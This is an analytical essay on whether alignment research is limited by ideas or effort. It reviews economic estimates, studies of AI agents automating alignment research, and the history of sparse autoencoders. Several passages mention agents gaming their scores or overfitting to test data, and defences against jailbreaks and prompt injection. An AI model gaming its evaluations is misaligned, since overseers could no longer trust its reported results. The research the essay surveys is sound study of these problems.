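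The same history can support both answers. Suppose a laboratory's headcount stays the same while wages double and the price of compute falls to a fifth, making staff ten times as expensive relative to compute. If the laboratory uses 100 times as much research compute as before, its compute per person has risen by the square of the change in relative prices, so σ is 2. Now suppose its largest training run has also grown 100-fold. The laboratory can still run only as many large experiments as before, and each one costs 20 times as much, or ten times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per person has stayed the same despite a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 0.

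The next table shows how the estimates changed when Whitfill and Wu varied the data or the method.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

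They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception. A value below 1 would make staff and compute gross complements, though with a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could easily be 1.

The data are a bigger problem than the choice between these versions. Headcounts include everyone from researchers to product staff. Some wages come from financial statements, but many are from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

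That assumption has little effect on the first estimate if the true ratio was roughly constant, even if it wasn't a third, but it is a much bigger problem for the second. If research compute is assumed to be always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run is constant by construction. Once the equation also accounts for training compute, only headcount can vary on its left-hand side. The estimate near zero then means that headcount didn't follow relative prices among observations with similar training compute, which is weak evidence about whether experiments and people can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

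The ratio of experiment compute to training compute may not have been 1 to 3 even in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of 9 to 1. The two figures may define research compute differently.

The first estimate also has a problem, because adding training compute to its equation changes σ enormously. That shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. The first estimate has better data behind it, but this result is a good reason to doubt its form. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

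### Bottlenecks in models of recursive self-improvement

These economists care about the question because of recursive self-improvement, the loop in which better AI systems speed up AI research. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, this loop can weaken if agents lack research taste and so still need people, if experiments need more compute than a laboratory has, or if training runs short of data. These shortages need not stop progress completely, but each makes further gains in AI capabilities less useful to the next round of research, so an acceleration can begin and then fade.

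They give the example of a system that needs two processes, where AI can improve only one. If each process uses 1 unit of compute, making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, but no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 1. The result is a growth spurt. Measurements of AI's contribution would show no bottleneck during the spurt but a severe one later.

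Tadepalli separates two ways in which AI can improve at research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. A return of 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort doubles the capability or efficiency in question. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both returns to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the bottleneck.

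Better capability and better efficiency can both raise research output at any given moment, but the lower of the two returns is a bottleneck in the long run because it alone determines the growth rate. Raising that return from 1.07 to 1.5 would change the long-run growth rate a lot, while raising the higher one from 3.45 to 5 would not change it. A production function with smooth trade-offs today can therefore follow something like Liebig's law over a long enough period.

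The estimates are very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, but that figure depends on the model being right. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training, so it can't show whether either would bind first.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, surveys a broader set of possible obstacles. They think automation could overcome these obstacles, but they call the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. They also list time as an obstacle, which more staff or money can't easily remove. A training run can take three months or more, so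 a laboratory that must see each result before starting the next run can complete only about four a year, however many agents it has. They say there is no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress.

Better measurements are possible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams more labour, more compute or both, possibly using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with twice of both. If a manager answered 30%, 40% and 100%, the joint gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains, which would suggest that the inputs are complements. This questionnaire would follow the ecologists' design, but it would measure only what managers believe would happen.

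The data may also be going out of date. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI announcement that, by July 2026, the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Compute used this way is a form of labour, so a study that counts people as one input and all compute as the other no longer separates labour from compute.

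### From code and compute to ideas

None of these studies measures ideas. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the person who thinks of an experiment and the person who runs it both count as staff. Their σ measures how well people can substitute for compute, and it is compatible with any relationship between ideas and effort. Whitfill and Wu do suggest that researchers with more time to think could design better experiments or choose them more carefully, and so need fewer. Ideas would then save compute, but headcounts can't show how often this happens.

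The number of pull requests has the same limitation, because a hundred of them may implement one good idea or a hundred poor ones.

Alignment research also lacks an agreed measure of output. Capabilities researchers can at least measure how much compute it takes to match an older model. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance in basic training fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. No comparable figure exists for progress on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

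Even ecologists, who can measure growth by weighing plants, have to be careful about which output they measure. Harpole and colleagues point out that the nutrients that limit plant growth may differ from those that limit other processes, such as the decomposition of dead leaves. Suppose someone ran a two-by-two experiment on alignment teams and got these results (again invented).

| Measure | Neither | More ideas | More effort | Both |
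|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 10 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
| Findings that other teams could replicate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Adding either input alone increased the number of papers the teams produced (independent co-limitation), so a funder who wanted more papers could buy whichever input is cheaper. The number of replicated findings rose only when both inputs were added (simultaneous co-limitation), so a funder who wanted more of those would have to buy both.

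## Experiments that vary ideas and effort separately

Experimenters can vary the inputs to research, as ecologists vary nutrients, by giving a team an idea, a direction or more time and seeing whether its results improve. Four recent studies have tried parts of this, two of them on alignment problems. None combines different amounts of ideas with different amounts of effort, so each only partly tests whether the two are complements.

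### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) kept effort roughly constant and varied the source of the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 natural language processing researchers one idea, either from a human expert or from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than those in the other three studies. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and then wrote short papers. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea scored the papers from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones reviewers had given the same ideas before anyone tested them.

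| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

Before testing, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, and their score on each had fallen significantly more. The final difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point. The study is therefore better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas than that those ideas were worse.

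People with AI ideas worked for 94 hours on average, while people with human ideas worked for 113. If ideas and effort are complements, this difference could explain part of the fall, but probably not much of it, because reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for how faithfully they had followed the idea.

These results matter for a team with a backlog of ideas, because it can replace a weak idea with a better one only if it can tell them apart before testing. In this study, scores before testing were mostly a poor guide to scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, the ones that had excited reviewers most even tended to excite them less once the results were in. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.2, for example, the half of a team's ideas with the better first scores would turn out only 0.16 standard deviations better than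 average, compared with 0.8 if the first scores were perfect predictors.

A team that can't rank its ideas has to test them, so a longer list helps little unless the team can also run more tests. That makes ideas and effort complements, at least for ideas that are hard to judge on paper. But the study can't show the value of further work, because researchers normally revise a method that isn't working, and the experiment's rules didn't allow that.

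### Nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues' study is different because a computer can score every attempt. It tests weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers between the weak teacher's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. In a made-up case, the weak teacher picks the better of two chatbot replies 60% of the time, and the strong model would do so 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 65% after training on the teacher's answers, the method has recovered a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25.

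Research problems like this are outcome-gradable, meaning a computer can score success. Anthropic says in its summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that it chose the problem for this reason and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. We can't tell from this comparison whether ideas or effort made the difference, because too many things changed at once. The agents could propose new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents also worked more hours, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in only 112. And the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this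 let the agents tune their methods to the test data, so 0.97 is probably too high.

A second comparison is more useful. The nine agents that reached 0.97 each started from a different direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. These directions were too vague to count as testable ideas. Another nine agents started without a direction. Their score rose more slowly and ended a little under 0.69, almost triple the researchers' 0.23.

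The agents without directions did worse partly because they duplicated each other's work. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of methods, then measured how evenly the agents were spread across them. Agents with directions stayed spread out, while those without soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The exponent λ in Charles Jones's equation for new ideas allows for this kind of duplication.

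A few words of direction therefore seem to have made the same number of agents much more productive. If direction helped by preventing duplicated work, it should help a large team more than a small one, which would make direction and effort complements. But both teams had nine agents, so the comparison can't confirm this.

Language models may tend to propose a narrow range of ideas in general. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas that nine models proposed after reading summaries of the same earlier work. About 12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. Part of this gap may exist because the human ideas had all survived testing and peer review, while the models had only been asked for a proposal.

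Wen and colleagues also tried giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and the agents did much worse than with vague directions. The pool of ideas was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, and agents wasted compute on many ideas that sounded principled but didn't work. These results come from development runs, which Wen and colleagues didn't repeat at full scale, but they fit the finding that AI ideas often look better before anyone tests them.

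The agents' methods only partly carried over to other problems. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and that model was much weaker at code.

Anthropic calls the method that brought no measurable gain on a production model the agents' most effective, but it was the one that had scored 0.78. Its failure therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done there. Wen and colleagues suspect the signal they drew from the production model was too weak, and they had tried only one way of getting it.

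### Volume of attempts in place of taste

Researchers often say that AI agents lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Anthropic suggests that volume may compensate for this. In its study, agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, so the researchers' taste wasn't a reliable guide on this problem either.

Whether many attempts can make up for weaker ideas depends on the cost of each attempt. If a researcher's ideas work one time in five and an agent's work one time in fifty, the researcher needs 5 attempts per success on average and the agent needs 50. The agent is therefore cheaper if each of its attempts costs less than a tenth as much, which is quite plausible for short experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an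 hour, not counting processors, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

The advantage would shrink if experiments took longer. Each method in that study trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor. If each attempt took a week, 150 attempts in a row would take almost three years. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a longer paper on the same experiments, raises this problem for failures that appear only when a model works on a task for days. Its suggested remedies include training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, which would make the process rely partly on taste again.

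Volume also needs a trustworthy score. Suppose the scoring passes every method that works, but also passes 5% of those that don't.

| | Attempts | Methods that work | Failures that pass anyway | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 83% |
| Agent | 100 | 2 | 4.9 | 29% |

The scoring is equally accurate in both cases, but most of the agent's apparent successes are false because it tried so many bad ideas. Agents also sometimes game their scores, which produces more false successes. Someone then has to check every apparent success more carefully, and if that takes an expert's time, much of the saving disappears. So trying many ideas is a good substitute for taste only when both the attempts and the checks require few resources.

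### One more human idea

Chen and colleagues tested whether giving agents a human idea helps. They studied ten ways AI models misbehave, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that would reduce the behaviour in a small model. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that failed to improve any one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however much it improved the others.

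They also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

This is weak evidence about whose ideas were better. The researchers had up to eight hours to write each proposal, but they never saw a result and couldn't revise anything. The agents could try again after every score, and their figure is the best of about 150 methods. Some of that advantage is luck, because if all methods were equally good and differed only through measurement noise, the best of 150 would score more than 2.5 standard deviations above average, while the best of four (roughly the number of human ideas per problem) would score only about 1 above. At least some of the agents' gains were real, because for all ten problems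 their top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the human and agent results aren't directly comparable.

In their next, better-controlled experiment, they compared 30 new runs that each began with one of the human ideas against 30 runs on the same problems in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents with a human idea had to implement it faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores.

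Giving each agent in a team a different human idea didn't help either. For jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* compares teams with no human idea, teams sharing a single idea and teams with five different ideas, with seven runs of each. The teams with no human idea finished highest on average, though not by enough to rule out chance. Teams with five ideas started with a wider range of methods, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts.

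We would expect this result if effort alone limited these teams. But the experiment tested only the value of adding one more human idea. Before every run, other agents had surveyed the literature and written up published methods as step-by-step recipes. Chen and colleagues point out that teams with and without a human idea read such surveys, so both had plenty of human ideas to work from.

The new ideas were also often close to what the agents would have tried anyway. In the work on deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure, and both drew on the same earlier research. AI judges rated the novelty of human ideas at 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and rated the agents' winning methods at 39 and 42. If ideas are random draws of similar quality, as in Charles Jones's model of recipes,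 an extra idea after 150 attempts has a 1 in 151 chance of being the best so far.

### Taking ideas away

The researchers also tested the value of ideas by taking some away from teams working on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. A team with a literature survey but no internet access closed 29.4% of the gap, while a team with neither closed 20.7%. Losing the survey therefore seemed to lower the result by nearly 9 percentage points.

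That is very weak evidence, because each figure comes from one run. A team with the full setup, including the internet, closed only 23.3%, so losing the internet apparently raised the score by 6 points. Chance is the most plausible explanation. The researchers also report that repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these scores do.

Restricting the methods a team could use had a larger effect. The researchers limited one team to plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but let it build any examples it liked. That team closed only 4.5% of the gap. A second team could also penalise the model for straying from the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and it closed 18.7%. A team that could use any method closed 26.4%. Each result again comes from a single run, but the first and last teams differ by nearly 22 points, more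 than any difference in the survey experiment. The team limited to plain fine-tuning tried more methods than any other team, so extra attempts didn't make up for the missing ideas.

Removing a whole class of ideas can cause a large loss even when adding one more idea brings no gain. The production function with σ = 0.5 shows the same pattern. A team with 100 units of ideas and 10 of effort produces 18.2 units of output. Cutting its ideas to 1 unit would reduce output to 1.8, but adding another unit to the 100 would raise it by less than 0.02. Past ideas can therefore account for most of what a team achieves even when it would gain almost nothing from another.

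It is harder to explain why starting directions helped in the weak-to-strong study when human ideas didn't help here. Chen and colleagues' agents may have needed outside suggestions less because they began with a detailed survey of methods. Wen and colleagues gave their agents code for a few known methods and some background knowledge, but don't describe a comparable survey.

The suggestions also differed in how specific they were. A direction such as "reweight the data" left an agent free to find something that worked, while a human proposal committed the agents to building a particular method first. Wen and colleagues' own agents did badly with specific ideas, which suggests that this difference mattered.

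A third possibility is that breadth was more valuable on the weak-to-strong problem. On that problem, the agents without directions crowded into a few families of methods and did worse. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also crowded together, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own answers, but their scores kept rising. If most of the good methods for a problem belong to one family, spreading agents across many families wastes effort.

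Finally, the benefit of directions that Wen and colleagues found may be partly luck, because they ran only one team with directions and one without. Chen and colleagues ran 30 of each, so their later result is more reliable, although it applies only to specific ideas. Running several teams with and without vague directions, and with and without a literature survey, would show which explanation is right.

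### Research questions without a score

Few of the questions that matter in alignment have a score that agents can improve step by step. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two AI research questions without such a score, each taken from an unpublished paper. One agent studied how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other studied how to detect that data in a table have changed since a model was trained on them. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional compute credit to produce a conference paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

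They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. They had also started with promising ideas. Both sets of authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

The agents then dropped good hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agents still produced follow-up ideas, but few were good. David Africa, an author of the persona paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

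Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, though more effort might have helped. Their tests were too small, and larger ones might have saved some of the better hypotheses. The agents had the money for larger tests but lacked the judgement to decide which hypotheses deserved more work. A bigger budget wouldn't have supplied this judgement, which doesn't fit neatly under either "ideas" or "effort".

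GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, made similar mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the second question. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, and by the time it scaled up a candidate, it had little left for writing the paper.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the agents'. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. But the reviewers gave specific reasons that others can check, such as a general conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts. These problems are serious enough that a friendlier reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

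### Whether evaluation is the next constraint

Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck, because agents can supply the ideas and effort but people still have to find measures on which agents can improve without merely fitting the test.

The best evidence for this comes from runs in which agents worked on a single benchmark. One team tried to make a model resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents were working on. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports a similar result for jailbreaks. Each of three teams of eight agents improved its score on its own benchmark, but the teams' best methods had almost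 no effect, on average, on benchmarks they hadn't seen.

When agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, the gains did carry over. The agents were about equally capable in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of evaluation. For the teams with one benchmark, evaluation was close to a bottleneck in the strict sense, because more attempts raised the score without improving the models in general.

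Even with several benchmarks, the score eventually became a poor guide to how safely the models behaved. The researchers took methods from different points in the ranking and tested them in open-ended conversations, where an AI auditor invented situations that might lead the model to misbehave. The audit's deception score, where lower is safer, was 8.1 for a method at the bottom of the ranking, 5.4 for one in the middle and 5.7 for the winner. The audit therefore detected no benefit from the agents' work in the top half of the ranking. Better evaluations might have helped, but the researchers note that the small models may have been about as safe as this amount of training could make them.

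In Si and colleagues' study, 43 people spent about 4,400 hours carrying out ideas, and reviewers spent about 160 hours on 181 reviews. Reviewing took less than 4% of the combined time. If AI agents had carried out the ideas, almost all the remaining human work would have been reviewing. Ten times as many projects would then need about 1,600 hours of expert review, even if each review took no longer than before.

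The claim doesn't fit the open-ended projects as well. The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. Over 15 rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The criticism was largely correct, but they couldn't make good use of it, so more of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the papers. However, Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the AI reviewer was, because it never received a good paper.

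Evaluation isn't wholly separate from ideas and effort. Deciding how to measure deception means working out what counts as deception, and that reformulation of the problem is itself an idea. Building the benchmark and checking that it works takes effort. A researcher could therefore accept everything Wen and colleagues found and still say that alignment is short of ideas about what to measure.

The claim is most convincing as a ranking for outcome-gradable problems, where an hour spent improving the evaluation probably helps more than an hour spent proposing another method. For research that is harder to supervise, Wen and colleagues hope better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help. If a strong model can learn well from a weak teacher, people might be able to train AI systems to judge research that people can't reliably judge themselves. The mixed results on code and the failure on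 a production model suggest this is still some way off.

### The missing two-by-two

None of these studies gives some teams more ideas, some more effort, some both and some neither. The sycophancy runs come closest, because the researchers report the best score after 150 attempts as well as at the end of each run.

| Methods the agents could use | Best score after 150 attempts | Best score at the end |
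|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Any method | 23.3% | 26.4% |

Attempts beyond the first 150 added 1.6 points to the restricted team's score and 3.1 points to the unrestricted team's. Measured in points, effort helped more when there were more ideas, so the two look like complements. The percentage gains suggest the opposite, since the extra attempts raised the restricted team's score by 55% and the unrestricted team's by only 13%. Each row of the table is a single run, and the runs had different lengths, so these differences could easily be noise. The table is better evidence that the permitted methods mattered than that ideas and effort are complements.

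A proper experiment would use separate teams for each of the four combinations. A team told it has 800 hours may explore more widely than one told it has 80, so stopping a long run early isn't the same as running a short one. At Wen and colleagues' cost of $22 per agent-hour, four teams, one per combination, would cost about $39,000, and forty would cost about $390,000. The researchers would judge the results on benchmarks that no team had worked on.

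Varying the supply of ideas is harder than varying effort. Withholding a literature survey from an agent doesn't remove published ideas, because its underlying model probably learned many of them in training. Forbidding certain methods works better, but it can only test ideas that somebody has already had.

Unpublished papers could avoid this problem. Researchers could repeat Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, tell half the agents the original authors' main insight, and vary the budget separately. Reviewers who didn't know which agents had received the insight would grade the papers. If the insight alone led to good papers, the agents had lacked an idea. If it helped only with the larger budget, they had lacked both an idea and effort. If the papers were still bad with both, ideas and effort of this kind weren't enough, and researchers would next test the agents' judgement.

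## How the limits on one alignment agenda changed, 2022 to 2026

Until someone runs such an experiment, the history of a real agenda is the closest we have to a test of whether the limit on research alternates between ideas and effort. The work on sparse autoencoders is a convenient case because it is recent and mostly public, and researchers have often written frankly about what went wrong.

### Imbalances and reverse salients

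Historians of technology have long studied how limits change. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, asked why inventors work on some problems and not others, when a firm would gain from cutting any of its costs. He answered that when the parts of a process depend on each other, improving one part makes the weakness of another hard to ignore. In the 1890s, bicycle makers began shaping the outside of wheel hubs with a tool that worked faster than the drills they used on the inside. They couldn't get the full benefit of the faster tool until they adopted a drill with an oil channel that cooled its cutting edge. Rosenberg called such mismatches imbalances.

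Sometimes two parts take turns being the weak one. Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving, so spinning had to catch up. Inventors then improved spinning so much that weaving fell behind, until Cartwright introduced the power loom. But the contest can also end, as it did in the sixteenth century when armourers lost to gunsmiths because armour thick enough to stop a bullet was too heavy to wear.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrification, used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a system that has fallen behind the rest and holds the whole system back. Dedehayir (2009), in *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept*, distinguishes a reverse salient, which stands in the way of a goal that people are trying to reach, from a bottleneck, which needs no attention if the system's output is already good enough. A reverse salient can also be an institution. In one case Dedehayir cites,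 the bodies that managed music copyright held back mobile music in Japan and Korea.

Hughes's main example was Edison's direct-current system, which couldn't deliver electricity cheaply over long distances. Edison tried a three-wire system, different arrangements of generators, and storage batteries. These helped, but the solution was alternating current, which required a different system. An agenda that runs into trouble raises the same question of whether its method can be repaired or must be abandoned. Repairs also may not last. According to the blog Rough Type, reverse salients can return where people thought they had solved the problem, as in refrigeration.

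### Three questions for dating a constraint

Rosenberg and Hughes compared the parts of a system, while the dispute about alignment concerns ideas and effort. Correcting a weak part usually takes both, so knowing which part lagged doesn't reveal which input was short. Three questions come closer to that:

1. Was there a backlog of untested ideas? If there was, effort was probably short.
2. Did added people or compute visibly speed up results? If they did, effort or compute was limiting at least the results that people were counting.
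3. What did the researchers themselves say was missing?

Below, an answer is labeled documented if researchers stated it at the time or reported results that show it directly, and inferred if it is an interpretation of what they did.

### 2022: the superposition hypothesis

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model's activity hard to read neuron by neuron. One possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' patterns of activity overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French.

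Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. In the basic version, the network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild x:

- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the network fits three features into two dimensions by giving them directions 120° apart, with b = 0. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the calculation gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so each appears at half its true strength. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together only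 0.7% of the time, compared with 50% if each is active half the time.

The trained networks behaved this way. In a version with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When features were active 4% of the time or less, the network spread every feature over two neurons.

Elhage and colleagues documented this backlog, writing that they couldn't investigate how superposition develops during training as thoroughly as it deserved. They also found that networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples (small changes to an input that cause errors) as superposition formed. They briefly tried the reverse, training networks to resist such attacks in order to remove superposition, but this worked only with attacks 80% as large as the input. Stronger attacks might have done better, but the researchers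 wanted to try other approaches first because of the cost and complexity.

Researchers took years to follow up some of these ideas. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) returned to the link with adversarial vulnerability more than three years later, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still examines how the toy model behaves. Compute can't have been the main obstacle, since Elhage and colleagues could train a thousand copies of a small network and keep the best. More likely explanations are a shortage of researchers or a low opinion of these particular ideas, but both are inferences.

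The researchers also had no tested way to find features in a real language model, where nobody knows what to look for. They knew what to look for in the toy model because they had built its inputs out of features.

### 2023: the first dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a method for finding them. The steps in a common version are:

1. Run a large amount of text through a finished language model and record the activity of one layer. Each recording is a list of D numbers, h.
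2. Convert h into a much longer list of K numbers, z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ).
3. Rebuild the original from the longer list, ĥ = W_d z + b_d.
4. Adjust the weights to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_K|). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero, so that a few of them have to account for each recording. The language model itself doesn't change.
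5. For each entry of z, collect the texts on which it is largest and see what they have in common. To check the interpretation, add or remove the corresponding direction in the model's activity and see how the output changes.

Researchers call the entries of z features, in the hope that they match the model's own, and the whole collection a dictionary.

In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, reported that features found with sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features.

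Whether the agenda had been short of ideas until then depends on what counts as the idea. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) cites work from 2011 and 2014 in which sparse autoencoders trained on images found features such as edges. If the idea was the method itself, it had been available for over a decade, and the agenda lacked someone to try it. If the idea was to apply the method to a language model's activity, the agenda was short of ideas until someone thought of doing that.

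The claim that these papers left a backlog of ideas to test is mostly an inference. Huben and colleagues named possible uses, including mapping a model's circuits and editing its behaviour, but these were more directions than testable proposals. Still, a new method that could be run on any layer of any open model would have given people plenty to test. It also took orders of magnitude less compute than training the original models. Researchers did not yet have a way to list all of a model's features in order to guarantee that it would not do anything dangerous, such as deceive people. Huben and colleagues called this an "ambitious dream" and hoped their work was a step towards it.

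A rival plan was to build models without superposition from the start. Researchers already had this idea, but the 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* says it has proved difficult and may be impractical without orders of magnitude more compute.

### 2024: millions of features

The next phase looks most like a shortage of effort and compute. The dictionary that Anthropic studied most closely in 2023 had about 4,000 features. Seven months later, in May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, whose largest dictionary had about 34 million, roughly 8,000 times as many. Those features came from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million features from GPT-4. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and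 doing more basic science on them.

More people and compute produced bigger dictionaries of features much faster. The method changed in some ways but kept the same outline. The dictionaries were still incomplete, and Anthropic said that finding all of a model's features with its current techniques would take far more compute than it took to train the model.

But bigger dictionaries are useful only if their features are the right ones. Researchers mostly judged dictionaries by how well they reconstructed the model's activations, how few features they used at once, and how easily someone could describe each feature. A dictionary can do well on all three measures without helping anyone make a model safer.

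### 2024 to 2025: defects and negative results

The penalty in step 4 causes one defect, which Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption in 2024. Suppose a model represents "this word starts with E" and "this word is *elephant*" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever the word is "elephant". A dictionary with one feature for each has to activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "elephant" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can represent both by itself at a strength of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with E" feature then does not activate on "elephant", so anyone using it to find words beginning with E will miss that word.

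Google DeepMind published the most thorough account of the agenda's troubles in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They tested this on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training. They compared the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect one property directly from a model's activity.

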